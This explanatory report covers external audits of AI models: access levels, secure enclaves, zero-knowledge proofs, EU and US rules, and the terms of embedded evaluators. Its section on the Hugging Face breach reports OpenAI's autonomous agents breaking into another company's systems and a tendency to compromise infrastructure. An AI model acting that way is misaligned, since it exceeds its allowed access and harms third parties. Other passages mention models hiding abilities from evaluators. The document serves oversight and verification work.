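The auditor can also avoid learning secrets it doesn't need. To check the claim about cyberattacks, it has to fine-tune the developer's model but does not have to know the mixture of training data. It needs the data only when the claim is about the data, such as a claim that the developer removed a hospital's records. Any confidentiality agreement should cover the owner's methods but not the audit's findings.

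### Personal data in training sets and logs

A chatbot's logs may contain medical questions and family quarrels, and a lender's files show what people earn and owe. These people may never have agreed to let an auditor read this information, and each extra copy increases the risk of a leak.

Removing names or sensitive details may not be enough to protect people. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, attackers used explanations to infer a sensitive attribute even when the data omitted it, because other details correlated with it. In another study, researchers reconstructed customers' private data from SHAP-like explanation reports on Google, Microsoft and IBM services. Owners should therefore treat the explanations themselves as personal data.

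How much an attacker can learn varies widely. In a study of home-equity loans, attackers tried to identify whose records were in a model's training data, using how much each applicant would have had to change to get a different decision. They identified about 5% of the people in the data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In several tests on two other datasets, the same approach was barely better than guessing.

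An auditor who measures the gap in approval rates between men and women can run the calculation on the lender's machines and take away only the totals. Even totals can expose someone if the group is small enough. If only one woman over 80 applied for a loan, the approval rate for women over 80 reveals whether she was approved.

The lender should not decide alone what to remove from the records. If it deletes names and loan numbers from its log before the auditor sees it, the auditor cannot match the entries to letters that applicants kept, which is one of the few checks the lender cannot control. The auditor should therefore see the identifying details for the cases in its sample, on a secure machine. Privacy justifies controlling how the auditor handles records and what it takes away, but not preventing it from examining them.

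### Staff time and delayed releases

Audits take time and money, even from an honest owner. Charnock and colleagues note that setting up secure access requires experienced staff, whom a company may not have or may need for other work. Long evaluations also occupy employees and can delay a release, which matters when rivals are about to release their own models.

Developers have sometimes given evaluators very little time to test a model. Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

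Charnock and colleagues suggest shared standards, so the two sides don't have to negotiate every detail, and a single employee to coordinate the evaluation. They also suggest black-box access for minor updates and white-box access for models far more capable than earlier ones. The auditor can save more time by preparing its tests on an earlier version of the model.

Owners can also cause delays by granting access late and then citing the release date. An agreement should therefore give the auditor a fixed number of working days, counted from the day its access works. The cost of an audit may justify fewer audits or a simpler one for a small lender, but queries still can't answer a question that requires fine-tuning.

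### Google's claim that testing outputs is better

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google argued that deep access was unnecessary because "there will always be better methods for verifying the performance of an AI system" than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote the statement and call it unsubstantiated. If Google were right about all forms of deeper access, there would be no reason to take the risks above.

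Google had a point about source code, because the code contains instructions for training and running a model, but what the model has learned is in the weights. An auditor could read all of a lender's code without discovering that the model favours men, but would probably discover it by running 4,000 test applications through the model.

But "always" is too strong, even for code. With the code and the complete training data, an auditor can retrain the lender's model and check whether the result matches the committed weights, which no number of queries could establish. Google's comparison also leaves out weights and fine-tuning. Che and colleagues changed models directly and recovered hazardous knowledge that prompts had mostly failed to bring out.

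Casper and colleagues also note that an auditor who sees only outputs cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it, so the auditor may not know which of them refused a request. An auditor who has the weights can still test the outputs, so there is no need to choose between inspecting the weights and testing the outputs.

### Which objections hold at each level of access

| Access | Objections that remain strong | Objections that are weak |
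|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Distillation, if the auditor sees raw reasoning or answers without safeguards | Reconstruction through ordinary queries, which customers can also attempt |
| Grey-box | Reconstruction of small models, since logits can reveal a simple credit model in a few queries | Reconstruction of large language models, where the known attack recovers only the last layer |
| Hosted white-box | Stolen passwords; misuse of versions without safeguards; staff time | Theft of weights, if the machines really prevent copying |
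| White-box | Theft of weights | The claim that output tests are enough, when the model may be hiding an ability |
| Outside-the-box | Trade secrets and personal data | Theft of weights, which the auditor does not receive |

An owner with something to hide can raise the same objections as an honest one. A lender that knows its model favours men can cite trade secrets and privacy, and everything it says may be true. If honest and dishonest owners are equally likely to refuse a request, the auditor learns nothing from a refusal about whether the owner is honest.

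The auditor can learn more from a refusal by offering an arrangement that removes the stated risk. Suppose 20 of 100 owners have something to hide, and an auditor offers all 100 to work only on guarded machines, for example in a secure room at the owner's offices. If 14 of those 20 refuse, along with 16 of the 80 honest owners, then about 47% of the owners who refuse (14 of 30) are hiding something, compared with 20% of all owners. But if the arrangement does not keep the weights safe, more honest owners will refuse, and a refusal will again be weak evidence.

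## Giving deep access without handing over the model

An owner can let an auditor run white-box methods on a model while keeping the weights on its own machines. Casper and colleagues argue that technical, physical and legal safeguards could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level owners already accept in their everyday work. These safeguards address the owner's fear that the auditor will take the model, but not the auditor's fear that the owner will run a different model or make up the results.

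Tlaie and Farrell treat privacy and verification as separate technical problems because an arrangement can solve one without solving the other. If a lender runs every test itself and shares only the results, its weights stay private, but the auditor can't verify those results. Publishing the weights would let the auditor check every result, but they would no longer be secret.

### Running the auditor's code on the owner's machines

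With a research interface, the auditor sends the owner a program instead of a prompt, and the program runs on the owner's computers. It might run 1,000 prompts, record the activations of one layer, train a probe on half of them and return the probe's score on the other half. Some commercial services already offer a limited form of this. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without giving them its weights.

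The owner has to block programs that would copy the model out piece by piece, and it is hard to tell in advance which programs would do that. Casper and colleagues suggest that an owner should be able to object to a particular request and have someone else settle the dispute. They describe designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface as an open research problem. Until someone solves it, an auditor will probably have to give up some methods that it could use if it had its own copy of the model. The owner also sees every program, so it learns what the auditor is looking for.

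The interface gives the auditor no proof of where its results came from. Suppose an auditor asks a developer for its model's activations on 1,000 requests about hacking. The developer could invent the numbers, run a weaker model, or run the right model with a system prompt that tells it to fail. The auditor can catch crude inventions by requesting the same activations in two forms, for example in full and as a total, and checking that they agree. But a developer that runs a real second model behind the interface will pass every such check.

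The interface can still help the auditor prove that a model fails, because the auditor can try any successful attack prompt on the public service. But if a search finds no successful attacks, the auditor has to trust the developer that the search ran on the right model.

### Developing tests on a mock model

It is hard for an auditor to write a program for a model it has never seen. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal that first gives the auditor complete access to a mock model and mock data. The mock model accepts the same inputs and returns the same kinds of output as the real model, but contains none of the owner's secrets. The auditor develops its tests on the mock model, then submits them to run on the real one.

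An auditor can use a mock, such as a public stand-in model, to check that its code runs, but not to find which settings will work on the developer's model. A lie-detection probe might work best on the 20th layer of the stand-in but on the 50th layer of the real model. The submitted program therefore has to train a probe on each layer of the real model and choose the best one using examples set aside for the comparison. It should also report signs of a broken run, such as the number of empty answers, because the auditor will not be there to notice them.

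The auditor also finds it harder to follow up on unexpected results. With interactive access it could investigate one within minutes, but here it has to write a new program, submit it and wait for the owner's approval.

Testing code on a mock doesn't prove that the audit's results are real. If the final run takes place on the owner's machines, the owner will have read the code by then and can still invent the results. If the code fine-tunes the model on 128 hacking examples, for instance, the owner knows what to prepare for. Before submitting any code, the auditor should at least have the owner commit to the model's weights.

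### Working in a supervised room

An owner can instead invite the auditor to its offices and give it unrestricted white-box access in a secure room. Casper and colleagues point to the precedent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to examine nuclear facilities in person. The auditor can work faster and more freely in a secure room than through an interface. Tlaie and Farrell call on-site evaluation the preferred format but consider it unfeasible for now.

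The owner has to pay for the room and the staff who supervise it, and the auditor has to travel. Casper and colleagues doubt that, without some legal support, companies could make visitors keep secrets as reliably as employees do.

An auditor may be allowed into the owner's offices without getting access to the model, as happened to the researchers who visited OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Even an auditor who can query the model may be watching a demonstration, because the owner set up the machine and its program could be passing the queries to another computer.

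To rule this out, the auditor should install its own software on an empty machine, disconnect the machine from the network and compute its own hash of the weights file. This gives it nearly the same evidence as having its own copy. It can also bring answers collected from the public service and replay them on the weights in the room.

To prevent theft of the weights, the owner can limit how much data the auditor takes away instead of insisting on reading it all. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, so 10 megabytes of notes could hold less than a hundredth of 1% of it. A size limit does not protect secrets that fit in a sentence, such as a training method, so the owner has to rely on a confidentiality agreement for those.

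### Certifying a test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is hardware that runs a program in isolation and can certify which program it ran. The owner sends in its model and the auditor sends in its test. A program that both have approved then runs the test on the model and releases only the result.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains where the guarantee comes from. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages, and publishes certificates so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the company running the data centre can't read it. The chip also hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs a report of the hashes.

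Before sending in its test, the auditor checks this report:

1. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer.
2. The report must include a random number that the auditor has just chosen, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
3. The hashes must match those of the software the auditor expects.

A hash identifies a program but does not show what the program does. Trask and colleagues therefore want the software to come from public source code that anyone can rebuild into an identical file. If the owner swaps in a different program, one honest person can expose the swap by rebuilding the original and publishing the mismatch. The chip's lowest-level software is not public, so the auditor has to trust the manufacturer about that part.

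Each side may also want to hide some of its code from the other, because the owner's code for running the model can contain trade secrets and the auditor's code can reveal its methods. But hidden code might send the other side's secrets out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code if a tool confirms that those parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two lists of numbers, which cannot send data out of the enclave.

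The signed report identifies the software but not the weights, which the owner loads afterwards as data. An auditor who wants to know which model it tested should have the approved program hash the weights inside the enclave and attach the hash to the result. The auditor can then compare that hash with the owner's earlier commitment. With this addition, the owner cannot invent activations, because the auditor has approved the program that records them.

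The auditor still has to trust the manufacturer and the data-centre company not to collude. Someone could also forge a report if the chip's secret numbers leak or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates.

### What the enclave trials tested

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 pilot by Anthropic, AISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's proprietary model, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of AISI's confidential test. The partners ran the test on an Nvidia processor in Microsoft's cloud.

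Creating, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the researchers spent the rest agreeing on what to run. AISI's side could see the model's full architecture, which a company with a secret model would not want. The team also acknowledges that earlier enclaves had flaws that attackers could exploit, for example by causing faults in the chip.

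In 2026, OpenMined's software ran tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in which both the model's owner and the auditor had real secrets. The 2024 pilot had missed this central goal because it used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In one trial, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditor, used AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed. AILuminate is a benchmark that covers weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. In a second trial, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

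*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that evaluators tested Gemini without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. Trask and colleagues put the loss of speed at less than 5%, but they take that figure from Nvidia, which makes the processor. They found that legal agreements and code review delayed the work more than computing did. Their report shows that two organisations can run such a test, but it gives no scores for Gemini.

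The trials were meant to keep Google from training on the questions, whether by accident or on purpose. They offer less protection to an auditor who suspects the owner of faking results. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the services that signed and verified the enclave's report. Gemini also needed some proprietary code that the evaluators could not inspect or check against the approved list. Trask and colleagues say that AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders could not rebuild identical copies of the operating system, because each build includes private signing keys. The steps that Trask and colleagues describe also do not include comparing the loaded model with the one Google's customers use.

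A future audit could rely less on the owner. According to the 2024 paper, a third party can host the enclave, and anyone can run the service that verifies its report. An auditor could therefore choose a verifier it trusts and a cloud company with no stake in the result.

The AILuminate tests ran in a secure enclave but were still black-box tests, using only prompts and outputs. They did not show whether an enclave can handle the gradient searches or fine-tuning needed to check the developer's claim. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also ran on a single processor, while the largest models need many. The 2024 team warns that the timing of messages between processors could reveal information about a model. More trials may follow, since NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations.

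### Proving a result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner run a test on its own machine and prove that it did the calculation correctly, without revealing the weights. The auditor does not have to trust a chip manufacturer.

To see how this is possible, think of the model's calculation as a long list of equations, one for each addition or multiplication. The owner commits to its weights and to every intermediate result. The error in an equation is the difference between its two sides, so if the owner calculated honestly, all the errors are zero. The auditor then chooses a random number for each equation, and the owner has to show that

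r₁e₁ + r₂e₂ + … + rₙeₙ = 0,

where e₁ to eₙ are the errors and r₁ to rₙ are the random numbers. If even one error is not zero, the sum can come to zero only by luck. In the arithmetic these systems use, that chance is 1 in N when each random number can take N values, and N is so large that nobody could count on it. The owner also disguises the numbers in the check, which keeps the auditor from working out the weights. Real systems are more complicated, but many rely on random checks like this one.

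*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) describes a system called ZKAudit. The owner publishes hashes of its training data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. The auditor then sends a function to calculate, such as the gap in approval rates, and the owner returns the answer with a second proof. This proof includes hashing the weights again, so the owner cannot switch models after the first proof. The auditor learns the answer and the model's architecture, but not the weights or the data. ZKAudit does not protect against tampering with the data before training.

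The main drawback is how much computation the proof takes, because it has to cover every step of the calculation. A credit model with 1,000 weights needs roughly 1,000 multiplications per decision. A language model with 70 billion weights that uses each weight once per word piece needs about 35 trillion for an answer of 500 pieces. Proofs of training are harder still. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training runs for a long time, often involves randomness and is orders of magnitude more complex than producing an answer.

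Even for a small model, proving 4,000 decisions one after another would take about 11 hours if each proof took 10 seconds.

An auditor can save work by asking for proofs of only some answers. The lender commits to all its answers, and the auditor then picks a random sample for it to prove. If the lender has changed 14 of 400 answers, a sample of 100 has about a 98% chance of including at least one changed answer, which the lender cannot prove. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends sampling for systems that make very many decisions. It recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where the parties want to rely on cryptography alone, and enclaves where they are willing to trust the hardware.

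### A lender proves its approval gap

Suppose a lender refuses to show anyone its model's weights but agrees to prove how much its approval rates differ between men and women. The auditor prepares 4,000 applications, half from each group, and keeps them hidden until the lender can no longer change the model.

1. The lender publishes a hash of its weights and its cut-off for approval.
2. The auditor reveals the 4,000 applications.
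3. The lender runs them through its model, which approves 1,200 of the men (60%) and 960 of the women (48%).
4. The lender reports a gap of 12 points, with a proof that the committed model gives this result on these applications.
5. The auditor checks the proof.

In an ordinary audit, the lender could have reduced the reported gap to 5 points by changing 140 answers. Here it cannot produce a valid proof of a false figure, so it has to report 12 points or refuse to finish the audit.

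But the lender could train a second model that approves 59% of women and commit to that one instead of the model it uses on customers. It could then correctly prove that the committed model has a gap of 1 point, while real applicants still face a gap of 12 points.

To catch this, the auditor can collect decision letters from women who applied and ask the lender to prove that the committed model makes the same decisions. The two models must disagree about at least 11% of women, since one approves 48% and the other 59%. With letters from 25 women chosen at random, the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one decision that the lender cannot prove.

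The proof also covers only what happens after the numbers reach the model. If the lender's software lowers women's stated incomes first, the decisions can be unfair even if the committed model is fair. An auditor can detect this from decision letters too, as long as they use the details the women themselves submitted.

The result applies to the auditor's 4,000 applications, which may not resemble the lender's real applicants. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* mentions a 2025 method by Franzese and colleagues that proves fairness on the data a model receives in use. With this method, the auditor wouldn't need an artificial test set, but would still have to check that the lender had not left out any applicants.

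The auditor cannot use the same applications again, because the lender had to see them to run its model. If the model had run in an enclave, the auditor could have kept the applications secret and reused them the following year.

### Which arrangements provide both secrecy and proof

| Arrangement | Does it keep the weights secret? | Does it prove that the committed model gave the result? | Whom or what the auditor has to trust | Main cost |
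|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface on the owner's machines | Yes, if it blocks attempts to reconstruct the model | No | The owner, for every number | Building the interface and reviewing requests |
| Mock model, then a run on the owner's machines | Yes | No | The owner, for every number | Writing code without seeing the real model |
| Supervised room | Yes, if the owner limits what leaves | Only if the auditor controls the machine and hashes the weights | The hardware in the room | Travel, supervision and staff time |
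| Secure enclave | Yes, unless someone breaks the hardware or software | Yes, if the auditor can check all the software and the result includes a hash of the weights | The chip manufacturer, the data-centre company and whoever verifies the report | Legal agreements and code review |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, though it may reveal the architecture | Yes | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof | Computing, which grows with the size of the model |

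Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can each keep the owner's model secret while giving the auditor verifiable results. A supervised room can do the same if the owner gives up control of the machine. The auditor can also combine arrangements, for example by developing tests on a mock model and then running them in an enclave.

A zero-knowledge proof is practical for the lender because the model is small and the auditor wants a single number. The developer's auditor has to fine-tune a large model and look closely at what it does afterwards, so a room is the better choice. An enclave could also work if it were large enough for the training and the auditor knew in advance which tests to run.

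Every arrangement in the table needs a further check that the committed model is the one customers use. Enclaves could help with this too, if the owner used them for its public service. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft already offers a service that runs language models in enclaves, with a public policy specifying which versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved. With such a service, a developer's customers could check that the model answering them was the one the auditor had tested.

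### The RUSI taskforce's framework

The Royal United Services Institute set up a taskforce to work out how owners can give outsiders access safely. Hurel and colleagues published its framework in May 2026, after three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts in all. The framework centres on a table that rates risks such as theft, tampering and stolen passwords for each kind of access. A risk is high if an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, and low if the access helps only indirectly. The ratings are based on published research, known incidents and the experts' judgement, and Hurel and colleagues describe them as indicative.

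The framework then matches each risk with technical, procedural and contractual protections. Its protections against theft include enclaves, systems that block data export, logs of each session, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. It also recommends passwords that expire automatically, so that access does not continue after an audit ends.

The taskforce makes four main recommendations:

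- Companies should not let security concerns block evaluations that matter for safety.
- Everyone involved should use the same terms for levels of access.
- Owners and evaluators should agree on common security practices, such as giving evaluators only the access they need and only for a limited time.
- They should share information about incidents and update the framework as they learn more.

Owners and auditors need common terms for levels of access. Hurel and colleagues count fine-tuning a model as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. An owner and an auditor could therefore sign an agreement for "grey-box access" and disagree about whether it includes fine-tuning, the most useful test of the developer's claim.

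The framework addresses the developer's fears much more fully than the auditor's. Its list of attackers includes foreign states, criminals, competitors and insiders, but not a developer that falsifies results. It also makes the developer responsible for all technical protections. A developer could follow the framework by putting its model in an enclave that it runs and verifies itself. This would protect the weights, but the auditor would still have to trust the developer.

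An auditor who uses the framework should therefore add false results to its list of risks and negotiate protections against them in the same agreement. The agreement should let the auditor itself verify the enclave's report, hash the weights and receive the results directly. Session logs would show the owner how the auditor tests, so if the owner wants them, a third party could keep them and open them only if someone suspects a leak.

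## What the law requires, what owners have granted, and what the audit report must say

Some laws let public authorities require access to a model. A private auditor usually has only the rights in its contract with the owner, so the terms owners have accepted so far matter as much as the law.

### What EU authorities can demand

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Under Article 91, it can require a developer to hand over documents and other information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole.

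The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can demand access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Its request must give reasons and set a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act mentions source code but not weights, gradients or fine-tuning. Its wording seems broad enough to include them, but a developer could argue otherwise. If an expert appointed by the Commission needs to fine-tune a model to check a developer's claim about it, the expert should ask for fine-tuning access by name and explain why queries can't replace it.

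The lender falls under another part of the Act, because systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 74 gives national authorities full access to the documentation and the training, validation and test data of such systems, as far as their work requires. For a bank, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. To see the source code, it must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

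- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements.
- It has exhausted the tests and checks that rely on the lender's data and documents, or these have proved insufficient.

A supervisor that wants to retrain the lender's model needs the code as well as the data. To support a request for the code, it should keep a record of the checks it tried first and the questions they left unanswered. For now, it has little reason to use its powers to demand access, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

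Neither article gives any rights to a journalist, a university researcher or a firm that the lender hires. The Act also lets most lenders assess their own credit models without an outside body.

### What counts as "appropriate" access under the Code of Practice

Developers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show how they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, access can qualify as appropriate by following best practice, matching the state of the art, or being more innovative than either. The Code does not specify what an evaluator would receive in each case, so Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels.

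| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Access to the model | Queries; checkpoints; versions without safety training; raw written reasoning; the option to turn filters off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks words; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines; the filters themselves |
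| Information | System prompt; topics left out of the training data; the owner's assertions about its internal tests; details of safeguards | Settings used in the service; a detailed account of internal test methods | Contents of the datasets; full internal test reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

The minimum access in this table is higher than the black-box access an ordinary customer has. Charnock and colleagues infer parts of it from other clauses. For example, the Code requires developers to give the versions with the fewest safeguards to evaluators who monitor a released model, and the team reasons that evaluators testing a model before release should get them too.

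But an owner could meet AL1 and still refuse fine-tuning, the strongest test of the developer's claim. The auditor's best arguments for AL2 come from the Code's appendices. Appendix 3.3 calls for tests of whether safeguards withstand attack, and Charnock and colleagues think such tests may require fine-tuning. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for today's leading companies.

The levels also depend on what companies already do. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues placed white-box access beyond the state of the art, partly because no external evaluator had tried it on a closed model. If every developer keeps refusing white-box access, it will stay beyond the state of the art, and no developer will fall short by refusing it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that their levels will need updating.

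None of the three levels includes a way to confirm that the audited model is the one in use. An owner could grant all the access in AL3, but to the wrong weights, so the auditor has to add that check to the agreement.

Evaluators often get much less time than the Code's 20 days. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests, then received only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. Charnock and colleagues point out that longer tests also have a drawback, because the owner may change the model during the 20 days and the evaluator may end up describing a version that nobody releases.

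### Laws and promises in the United States

The relevant US texts include Illinois's SB 315, California's 2026 audit laws and a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). However each defines an audit, the auditor should check that it has an access clause specifying who chooses the auditor, whether access extends to weights and fine-tuning, and what happens to an owner who refuses. Without such a clause, an owner could satisfy a duty to be audited by hiring someone who sees only what the owner selects.

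In late September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The one-page accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and Reuters reported that it leaves open how the reviews should work. An auditor can cite the accord when negotiating access but cannot use it to compel access.

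Government investigators and courts can also order a company to produce documents and witnesses, which no invited evaluator can do, but they usually step in only after something has gone wrong. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

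### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate after its autonomous agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Two came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI.

The researchers were to have two days at OpenAI's offices but ended up with six, spread over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and told OpenAI, but received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, according to Reuters. If they had missed the gaps, they would have drawn their conclusions from an incomplete record. An auditor in this position should ask at the start for a list of every run, so that it can count what is missing.

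The three investigators had too much material to read themselves. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they reported that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability were significantly worse than those of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators' own tools were therefore a source of error, separate from anything OpenAI did.

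The researchers could not query the main model involved, so they could not repeat an attack under changed conditions to test an explanation of it. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI found its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the setup used for ChatGPT. An investigator who cannot run the model has to trust OpenAI for that figure.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the published report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They told Reuters that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed and that they stood by their findings. They praised the access they eventually received. They also said they had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted,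 edited and redacted the report.

Readers need that last admission to allow for possible bias in the report. An investigator who needs an invitation from the owner has a reason to soften its language, even if the owner never asks it to.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further by admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the owner's organisation with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", and his company endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

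Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group to sell Anthropic's products to other firms. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture referred NPR to press releases that did not address the conflict, and Anthropic did not reply to NPR's questions. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

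Non-profit evaluators have conflicts of interest too. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of computing power encourage it to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Because few people have the necessary skills, an auditor with no ties may be hard to find. The audit report should therefore list the auditor's ties, including non-financial ones.

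### Who decides what an evaluator can publish

In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Its unnamed sources said the companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The two sides had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can keep an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

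Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic replied that it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that it redacts confidential information as standard practice and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

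Anthropic then announced terms for METR that were closer to Amodei's promise. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR is in the third, which gives employee-like access with similar publication rights. SecureBio started in the first tier, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports.

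In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, and two research labs, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI.

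| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Code, data, training results and checkpoints, for agreed claims, models and periods | Raw reasoning from a few models, selected internal evaluations, and earlier transcripts |
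| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold material for security, technical or trade-secret reasons | OpenAI decides on each request for more |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

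Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that these terms are not comparable to "employee-like" access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could hide what an auditor of the developer's claim needs to report. Suppose the released model fails every hacking exercise and an unreleased one succeeds. A public report under these terms could give only the first result. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on them, but unlike a regulator, it is part of the organisation under assessment.

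Transluce won the right to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, and it will do so. Every auditor should ask for the same right. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also treats the right to explain the limits of its work in public as essential.

### Which employees an evaluator may talk to

Apollo can hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved. If other employees approach the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI first, according to the NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. She said that none can read the company's internal Slack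 messages, and that without such contact outsiders don't learn about their own blind spots.

OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can also suggest candidates for the list.

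Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's explanation quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

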